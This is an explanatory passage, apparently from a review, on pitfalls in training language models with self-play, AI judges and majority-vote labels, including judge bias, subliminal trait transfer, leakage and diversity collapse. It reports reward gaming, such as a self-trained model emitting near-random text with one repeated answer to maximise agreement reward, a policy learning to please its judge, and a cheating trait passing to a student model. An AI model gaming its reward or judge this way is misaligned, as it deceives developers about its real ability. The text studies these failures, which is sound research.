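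Swapping the roles or the order, with everything else unchanged, tests whether they affect the label. If the judge reads the same two replies in both orders, the share of verdicts that change shows how much position matters, and averaging the two verdicts removes most of the effect. Randomising the order is less effective because it stops position from predicting the right answer but leaves the judge's bias as noise in each label.

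### Judges that favour their relatives

Li and colleagues measured what happens when the model that writes the training data is also the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and each set of answers trained a separate copy of a smaller student model. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of students, Li and colleagues calculated

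leakage score = average over both students of (win rate from own judge − mean win rate) / mean win rate

A student's own judge is the model that wrote its training data, and the mean covers the two judges in the pair. If the bias is equal on both sides and there are no ties, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of comparisons under its own judge and 38% under the other.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
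|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage generally falls as the relation becomes more distant, but the evidence is narrow. Every row uses the same student, Mistral-7B, and training data from GPT-4o and Gemini, either directly or through a model trained on their answers. The judges in the last row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose verdicts may have been noisier, and noise alone would lower the score.

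Relatedness doesn't always produce a high score either. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another, even though each judge was assessing its own student. All the high scores in the main experiment involved Gemini. A low score doesn't show that the judges are fair, because the formula compares two judges and gives a score near zero if both favour the same style, however biased they are.

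Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the replies to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

The result closest to a conversation tree comes from students trained with DPO, where the large model only chose between two sampled replies instead of writing the training text. The score was 5.2%, which suggests that labels leak much less than text does, at least in one round. Tree methods often run several rounds with the same judge, which gives the policy more chances to pick up the judge's preferences.

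An inflated win rate would be high only with the judge used in training. Grading the same replies with a judge from another family would test for this. Of the remedies Li and colleagues tried on human-labelled comparisons, only calibrating the judge on separate examples helped much. It cut the excess of errors favouring the related model from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Paraphrasing the replies raised the excess slightly, to 18.7 points, which fits poorly with the style experiment and suggests that rewriting isn't a dependable fix.

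*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) instead trains a judge toward the collective preference of several models. This reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, but it can't be expected to help when all the models make the same mistake.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing style may not stop the leak, because a person or a program can't always find it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) by telling a model that it loved owls and having it write number sequences. A copy of the same model trained on these numbers then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Models with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

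Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary prose. A model told to love dolphins paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases was 19.1 points more likely to choose dolphins than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

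*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love owls changes its internal activity in roughly the same way as adding a fixed vector to it. The vector slightly alters which numbers the model writes, and a student that imitates those numbers learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along the vector's direction removed more than half of the trait's effect. A different model represents concepts differently, so imitating the same numbers doesn't teach it to love owls.

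Two findings limit the danger. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

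Later work suggests that subliminal learning can transmit more than a preference for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on number sequences from a model that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Another student learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, but did so in only 23.5% of cases. These experiments also used LoRA and copies of the same model, and the chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text alone.

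Changing model family is a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues moved biases between the Gemma and GPT families this way, and many filters failed to remove them even when given the specific bias to look for. Simple numerical summaries of the text's meaning identified the hidden topic better. Conversation is much closer to these broad datasets than to lists of numbers.

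### Traits in the labels alone

In all those experiments, the biased model wrote the training text. In a conversation tree, the policy often writes the replies and the judge only scores them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait could pass through the labels.

A neutral Qwen model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, another copy of Qwen, calculated how likely each sequence was with and without an instruction to love a certain animal. The sequence whose likelihood rose most with the instruction became the winner of a DPO pair, and the one whose likelihood rose least became the loser. One student trained on these pairs, and a second trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

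The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second on 82% of test questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. A second round of DPO weakened the overall shift for all three animals, while a second round of imitation training strengthened it.

Unlike ordinary training, this method subtracts the neutral judge's score to isolate the trait. When the judge instead read two replies and chose one, the effect became weak and inconsistent. With a judge biased only by its prompt, the first student came out ahead on 0%, 12% and 34% of questions for the three animals, so the preference more often moved in the wrong direction.

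Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score as a reward for GRPO. The reward was the likelihood the judge gave to a list of invented words or numbers, so this is still not a judge that writes a verdict. They compared pairs of students that started out identical and trained under judges with different favourite animals. To a first approximation, one training step moves the difference between the students' preferences by

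change ∝ Σ d(c) · k(c)

Here c is a reply, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' advantages for it, and k(c) is how closely raising the reply's probability is tied to raising the preference. A trait passes to the policy only if the judge's odd biases happen to favour replies that push the policy toward that trait. Some of these biases were easy to describe. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers in number lists.

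Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text type and animals, 17 showed clear transfer. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. They detected no transfer in individual tests with judges from another family or with larger judges from the same family.

The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Only two combinations showed a change in the animals the students named. A judge told to love harshness made a Qwen student describe itself as harsher, but choices inferred from its scores shifted by less than one percentage point. In two other tests, the student moved away from the judge's trait.

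These results matter for self-play because the policy and the judge are often copies of the same model, which is when traits are most likely to transfer. A judge identical to the policy has no new trait to pass on, so the risk arises when a developer gives the judge a persona, a list of principles or extra training.

Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training. The developer prompts two versions of the judge with opposite traits, has both score the starting policy's replies, and measures how strongly their disagreements favour replies that would push the policy toward the trait. In twelve tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the trait did not transfer in the three where this measure was lowest, but it did at some point in training in seven of the other nine. The check works only for traits the developer thinks to name.

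Filtering the data afterwards is less reliable. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to trace a trait to the training examples responsible for it. In one model, this worked well for a preference for dogs but less well for a preference for elephants. Ignoring the tokens on which teachers with different preferences would have disagreed usually worked better. But finding these tokens requires several such teachers, and a developer who doesn't suspect a trait won't have them.

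### Siblings on both sides of the split

Leakage can also happen after labeling, when a developer sets some data aside for testing. Branches from one tree share a patient, an opening and often many turns. A random split puts some of these branches in the training set and others in the test set, so a model can do well on the test by remembering the case.

Here is an invented example. A developer has 200 simulated patients, grows ten conversations from each, and sets aside a random 20% of the 2,000 conversations. The trained model diagnoses 90% of patients it has met in training and 60% of new ones, compared with 55% before training. A test conversation has no sibling in the training set only if its nine siblings are all in the test set as well:

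chance of no sibling in training ≈ 0.2⁹ ≈ 1 in 2 million

| Way of splitting | Share of test conversations with a sibling in training | Measured accuracy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten conversations per patient | almost 100% | 90% | 35 points |
| Random, two conversations per patient | 80% | 84% | 29 points |
| By patient | 0% | 60% | 5 points |

Splitting by root prompt, which keeps each whole tree on one side of the split, shows the real gain of five points. A random split can also make the wrong method look best, because methods that memorise more score higher on it.

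Trees that continue from the winning reply leak the label more directly. The prefix at turn 4 contains the reply that won at turn 3. If the turn-3 pair is in the test set and the turn-4 pair is in the training set, the training data shows which of the two test replies won. A reward model could then get the test label right by matching the winning reply to text from its training data.

The root has to include everything the trees share, which may be more than the first message. Baruch and colleagues, for example, don't describe keeping any of their patient profiles out of training, so their scores may show how well the therapist handles new conversations with the kinds of patient it trained on. Training only on patients who smoke and testing on those with obesity would show whether the skill carries over to a new kind of patient.

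### One model as patient, labeller and grader

In Preference Tree Optimization, the counselling study by Baruch and colleagues, GPT-3.5 played the patient, labelled the comparisons, and graded the policy trained on those labels. If GPT-3.5 gives higher scores to replies with a certain warm phrase, those replies win the comparisons, the policy learns to use the phrase, and the final score rises even if the counselling is no better.

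Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator might reward superficial features. They argue that using GPT-3.5 as both labeller and grader isn't the main source of this risk, because the model stayed fixed and a policy can exploit any automated evaluator. They are right that judge hacking could also happen with a different labeller. But final scores from a separate model might reveal the problem, whereas a grader with the same weaknesses as the labeller will tend to miss it. Keeping GPT-3.5 fixed doesn't help much, since the policy had seven rounds to learn what it rewards.

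They also report that the evaluator's scores correlated moderately with human assessments. This is some evidence that the questionnaires measure something real, but scores could still rise a lot without better counselling. The correlation could also weaken after training, when the replies contain more of whatever GPT-3.5 overrates.

The training still worked in a limited sense. From simulated conversations alone, a model with no instruction training learned to respond in ways that GPT-3.5 rated more highly in new conversations. The comparison between training with and without look-ahead is also more trustworthy than either gain over the untrained model. Both runs used the same patient, labeller and grader, so a general bias toward warm phrases should inflate both gains.

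Look-ahead could still have an unfair advantage. It lets the labeller see how the simulated patient reacts, so the run that uses it is trained more to please this particular patient, who then appears in the test. The shorter conversations don't resolve this. Counting turns requires no judgment from GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 still wrote the patient's side, and a short session isn't necessarily good.

An easy first test would be to use an outside grader. The untrained model and the best model from each run produced 288 test conversations in total, few enough for counsellors trained in motivational interviewing to score without knowing which model wrote which. A judge from another model family would be faster but might share some of GPT-3.5's errors. The next step would be to repeat the sessions with a different simulated patient. If the new grader confirmed the gains with the original patient but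 they disappeared with the new one, the therapist model would have learned how to handle GPT-3.5 rather than how to counsel people.

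## How the branches become alike

Even if no label leaks, a tree provides little training signal when its branches are nearly the same. This is diversity collapse, and it comes in three forms. Sibling replies can express the same idea in different words. A policy can produce a narrower range of outputs after each round of training. Two copies of a model in a long conversation can drift to the same few themes regardless of where they started.

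| What becomes alike | A suitable measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling replies to one prefix | Number of distinct answers or ideas | Someone has to decide when two ideas are the same |
| A policy's outputs over training | Entropy | It also falls when wrong answers disappear |
| Long conversations with different openings | Embedding distance between them at the same turn | A shared style or topic also makes distances small |

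An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings lie close together. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

effective number = e^H

Two equally common answers give an effective number of 2. If one answer appears 90% of the time and the other 10%, the effective number is only 1.4, although a simple count would still be 2.

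### How sameness starves training

Suppose four siblings each win with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that all four win or all four lose is

P(all match) = p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴

A matching group gives every sibling an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

| Chance of winning | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
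| 0.80 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

At p = 0.95, the program has to simulate about 22 conversations to get one group of four with mixed results, compared with fewer than five at p = 0.5. Larger groups are more likely to have mixed results, but each one requires more conversations. With groups of eight, the program has to simulate about 24 conversations to get one mixed group at p = 0.95.

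A high success rate p mostly means that the policy has learned the task, and harder tasks restore the training signal. Sibling replies that are too alike cause the same loss of signal even at p = 0.5, where the signal should be strongest. With four independent replies, the chance that all four win or all four lose is 12.5%. If half the time the replies are paraphrases that win or lose together, that chance rises to 56%.

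The signal also disappears when every sibling fails. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a set of competition problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The model had begun writing up to the length limit without giving a final answer. Nearly all its attempts failed, so in most updates there was no difference in reward to learn from.

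A judge that gives graded scores would make exact ties rare but wouldn't solve the problem. GRPO would train as hard on scores of 0.70 and 0.71 as on scores of 0 and 1, even though a difference of 0.01 between near-identical replies is probably noise in the judge.

### How alike are a model's replies?

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users and compared the replies' embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same one word for word.

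Two replies to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they should be much more similar than replies to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2 and make 0.8 look extreme by comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) went back to the original replies and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. For example, one reply might describe time as a river and the other as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

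A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't establish that two replies share an idea. Some of the repetition is still real, since ordinary pairs of replies scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. It is unknown whether human replies repeat as much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of them.

Counting ideas shows how varied replies are more clearly than measuring distance does. Jiang and colleagues described the replies to a request for a metaphor about time as two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new replies from 15 models and found that 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and candles. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2, but much of that variety came from replies that listed several options. Among the 617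 replies that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.9.

That last figure is the relevant one for a tree, where each branch usually follows one reply. Four replies drawn at random from those 617 would all use a river about 52% of the time. When they do, a judge comparing them could reward better phrasing but not a better idea. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so replies on most other topics should differ more.

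### When a policy narrows during training

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes a rapid loss of entropy as a consistent finding in GRPO-style training. According to *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), entropy can decay almost to zero, and earlier work found that low entropy limits gradient size, which makes later training less effective.

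The cause is visible in a single update. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, z, which determines its probability, π. For a small update, Yu and colleagues use the approximation

change in entropy ≈ −Cov( log π, Δz )

where Δz is the change in a token's score and Cov is the covariance across tokens. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model continues a proof with "so" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time. Rewarding "so" narrows the policy, while rewarding "but" widens it. Successful outputs contain many likely tokens, so ordinary training does far more of the first. Leaving out the run that failed, the approximation predicted the direction of the change in 95.5% of the intervals between saved checkpoints.

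But lower entropy isn't always a problem. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six reinforcement learning methods, several of which try to control entropy. A method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71.0% of the competition problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. On the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy and some of the lowest final entropy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and was less accurate. Entropy was a poor guide to accuracy in these experiments, though the ranking of the methods is uncertain because each result comes from a single run.

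The reason is that entropy combines variety among right answers with variety among wrong ones. If p is the chance of success,

H(output) = H(success or failure) + p · H(output given success) + (1 − p) · H(output given failure)

For example, suppose a policy uses each of two correct methods 20% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The effective number of outcomes is 7.6. After training, the policy might use the two correct methods equally often and always be right, or it might split evenly between one correct method and one wrong answer and be right half the time. The effective number is 2 in both cases, and the entropy is the same.

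Much of the uncertainty in real models occurs in failed attempts. In all twelve trained models, next-token entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, and in ten of them the difference remained clear when comparing attempts at the same questions. But training also narrowed the range of valid methods, relative to the original model, in every trained model where Yu and colleagues could measure it. They found a tentative link between keeping those methods and solving more problems when the model gets many attempts.

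Some training narrows a model's answers on purpose. Samanta and colleagues train models on the majority answer after a discussion and treat consistency as a goal in itself, measured as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Training raised this share by up to 27.6 percentage points on GSM8K. Accuracy also rose, so the lost variety in these experiments consisted largely of mistakes. A developer might want the same consistency for safety, because a model that refuses nine out of ten requests to help build a weapon still helps with one.

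This kind of success leaves less material for further training. If three copies each give the most common answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, all three give it on about 22% of problems. At 90%, all three give it on about 73%, and on those problems DPO has no dissenting solutions to pair with the majority's. This may partly explain why repeating the cycle added only one to three points. If the copies' mistakes are correlated, they can come to agree on a wrong answer just as easily.

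How a conversation produces its rewards also seems to matter. Sui and Hooi tracked entropy while training copies of a model to critique one another's solutions. Entropy stayed stable, much as it did in training on correct answers, but it fluctuated erratically when they rewarded answers for matching the majority. The model could still lose correct methods while entropy is stable, and they didn't measure that loss separately.

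### When copies talk for a long time

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an extreme case of drift. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do what they wanted. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, emoji or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

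Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not deliberately trained for it. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what the other just expressed. If each turn amplified a tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. The change would be barely noticeable in a single reply, so a developer who checks only the first few turns could miss it.

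Giving the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, reduced the problem, but about 13% of interactions in automated tests still reached the same state within 50 turns. Letting the copies end the conversation worked better. They usually stopped after about seven turns, after discussing consciousness and thanking each other but before reaching the emoji and silence.

Newer models drift to different places. Anthropic repeated the test on several generations for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model:

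| Model | Common pattern | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mainly about consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ends in spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mainly about the conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Ends in exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ends in circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but conversations still became repetitive. Some copies invented a small task to work on together, then abandoned it within a few turns. If a tree branched at turn 25 of such a conversation, the branches would mostly differ in how the copies said goodbye.

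Drift also occurs when the conversation has a subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They subtracted each topic's average embedding, leaving mostly style and approach. The models began in roughly the same region, and each moved toward its own area. They reached similar areas when some of the debates were repeated, and when neutral roles replaced the two opposing ones. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, which matches Anthropic's finding from a very different set-up.

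It is less certain how distinct these areas are. Ko and Geiping score separation by dividing the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies. This score can't fall below 1, and two identical clouds of replies would score 2, so a score above 1 doesn't by itself show separation, though Ko and Geiping treat it as a sign of it. All eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. The repeated runs are better evidence that the areas are distinct. The areas were also broad, so the copies had settled into a characteristic way of talking rather than a single conversation. When the copies had neutral roles, their opinions did not become steadily more extreme.

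The simplest precaution in training is to compare branches turn by turn. If the embeddings of conversations with unrelated openings grow closer as the conversations continue, the later turns contain less and less about the task. The developer can then shorten the conversations, let the copies end them, or branch earlier.

### What the remedies cost

Changing how the model samples its words is the easiest fix to try, but the evidence that it works is weak. Jiang and colleagues combined a high temperature with min-p, a method that adjusts how many unlikely words the model may choose from. This reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors also show no gain in diversity. These results don't rule out other changes to sampling.

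Personas add only a few sentences to the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of each model's replies spread over 66% more independent directions. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the replies that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the number of replies the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. Personas clearly change the wording, but the evidence that they produce more ideas is weak.

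Sui and Hooi use personas to keep their copies' solutions varied, but they didn't report a run without them. They note that at least one of four copies was right on 80.0% of AIME 2024 problems, while the group's top-ranked solution was right on 76.5%. The copies therefore differ sometimes, though this could be ordinary sampling variation. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 69.5% with two copies to 73.5% with four, then slipped to 72.9% with eight, which used roughly twice as much compute as four.

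Personas create a problem for preference pairs too. Two replies written under different personas answer different prompts, so the cancellation that DPO relies on no longer holds exactly. The program can delete the persona before training, but the policy then learns from text it might rarely have written without the persona.

Mixing model families costs more because the developer has to run several models. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may not provide real variety, because different models' replies are so similar. The lower end of their similarity range, 0.71, is about what Schaeffer and colleagues measured for different ideas, so some combinations may be much more useful than others. A pair averaging 0.82 probably adds less.

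Conversation then removes some of the variety the mixture provides. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer than when each model talked to itself. The figure ranged from 68.0% for two small GPT models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual final reply, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. A developer who wants independent ideas should therefore collect each model's first proposal before letting the models read one another's. Text from another model family can also be harder to learn from. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's negotiations were better but produced a worse policy.

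Earlier checkpoints of the policy are easier to obtain, because a training run usually saves them anyway. An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten checkpoints need only about 160 gigabytes of storage, although loading them during training takes time. They are more useful as opponents, as Irving and colleagues intended, than as sources of good replies, because an older copy repeats mistakes that the policy has since unlearned. Kenton and colleagues tested only for cycles when they matched older versions against newer ones, so it is unclear whether earlier checkpoints add variety.

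A direct reward for being different is hard to set. Suppose four siblings are all correct and each receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 for the one that uses an unusual method. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.73 for the unusual solution and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages, so reducing the bonus doesn't weaken its effect when the siblings' rewards are otherwise equal. If all four siblings are wrong, the same bonus strongly reinforces an unusual mistake. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoids this but requires a reliable checker.

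Other methods protect variety by changing the update instead of the reward. Some limit how far training can push particular tokens, and others rebalance the successful and failed examples. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, estimate how much each token will change the entropy and adjust its weight accordingly. Their method, STEER, beat the alternatives on six mathematics and three programming benchmarks. It adds little computation compared with generating the text. The gains are in accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, so they don't establish that a counsellor or a debater trained this way would produce more varied replies.

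Branching where the policy is uncertain puts the computation where siblings are most likely to differ. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small minority of high-entropy tokens marked the forks in a model's reasoning and accounted for most of the benefit of training. Finding these points takes little extra computation because the program already calculates the probabilities it needs. But uncertainty is also higher in attempts that end in failure, so this rule may grow many branches from conversations that have already gone wrong. Those branches are useful if the policy can learn to recover from such conversations, but if they all fail, their outcomes match and they provide no training signal.

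## Whether the signal tracks truth or shared belief

When several copies of a model reach the same answer, the answer may be right or the copies may share a mistake, and the conversation alone often isn't enough to tell which.

### When a vote beats its voters

Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority is right when at least three of them are:

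P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, because a wrong answer wins only when at least three of them make a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided that each is right more than half the time. This is the best argument for consensus labels, because enough mediocre but independent answers give a label that is almost certainly correct without any human work.

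If each voter is right less than half the time, adding independent voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, if five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. If all five always give the same answer, for example because they repeat the same line from their training data, the majority is right exactly as often as a single voter.

Voting is more reliable when a question has many possible wrong answers. If each of five voters is right 40% of the time and no two ever make the same mistake, the right answer wins whenever at least two of them find it, which happens 66% of the time. This helps in mathematics, where wrong answers can vary widely.

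A program can sample five answers independently, but their majority vote can still be less accurate than a single answer, even when the model's average accuracy is well above one half. This can happen because the model isn't equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on two thirds of yes-or-no questions and 20% of the time on the rest, so a single answer is right 70% of the time on average. The majority of five is right on almost all of the easier questions but on only about 6% of the harder ones, or 69% overall.

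### What repeated training does to each case

Training on consensus labels repeats this effect. As a simplification, suppose that after each round the model answers a question correctly as often as its majority vote did before that round. The last column shows a set of questions in which the model starts out right 70% of the time on two thirds of them and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Round | Independent, 70% at start | Independent, 40% at start | One shared draw, 70% at start | Mixed set |
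|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 84% | 32% | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 97% | 19% | 70% | 71% |
| 3 | 100% | 5% | 70% | 68% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 67% |

With one shared draw, all five answers match, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model doesn't change. In the mixed set, accuracy rises at first, then falls as the model becomes certain of its wrong answers. Agreement rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only agreement would see steady progress. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, for a single prompt, rewarding the most common answer drives its probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

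The table treats each question separately, but the model answers them all with the same weights, so training on one question changes its answers to others. This can make the results much better or much worse than those in the table.

### Self-training by majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer to that problem. They evaluated the model on competition problems that were not in the training data.

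At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers. The self-trained model's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's on each of three training sets. On two of them, it matched the best result from training on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, then fell sharply.

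The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. The result is worse than for the mixed set in the table, where the model at least keeps the right answers it has become certain of. The same collapse appeared on the easier MATH problems after longer training.

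*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder version, in which the model's reasoning stays mostly intact but it puts a consistent wrong answer in the answer box. The model's performance on other tasks, such as programming, hardly changed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested, except one specialised in mathematics, failed in some way under prolonged training. Collapse therefore seems to be the usual outcome of long training on majority votes, although its form varies.

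Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay it:

- They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step.
- They took the labels from the original model's votes and kept them fixed. The policy could then no longer raise its reward by changing the label.
- They trained only on the third of problems with the most lopsided votes. This delayed collapse and gave results comparable to training on correct answers for the whole set.

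Selecting lopsided votes doesn't require known answers, but it works only if the model is usually right when its answers are consistent. On a subject with a popular misconception, this method would select the misconception.

It is still surprising that training on so many wrong labels works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to batching, since each update sums the gradients from many problems. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

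Suppose 80 correct labels each push the model one step north. If 20 wrong labels each push it one step in a random direction, the wrong labels add up to about 4.5 steps, and the model moves within about 3 degrees of north. If all 20 push east, the model moves 14 degrees east of north. A batch ten times as large reduces the random error to about 1 degree but leaves the shared error at 14.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards used to train Qwen3-1.7B and comparing the resulting updates with the update from correct answers. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

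| Reward | Share of responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flipped by a shared rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flipped by the same rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Majority-vote mistakes behaved like random ones, while mistakes that followed a rule soon ruined the update. In the first batch for a larger model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

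This also explains how training can correct the model's majority answer to a question it usually gets wrong. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from training on others.

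Training on correct answers still produced a better model. On the full test set of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. The run may also have stopped just before performance began to decline. Its 20 steps covered about 5,100 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Wilson and colleagues saw entropy rise sharply after step 15 and didn't study what followed. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different models, but giving every problem the same fixed answer is a clear example of a mistake shared across a batch.

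### How many mistakes models share

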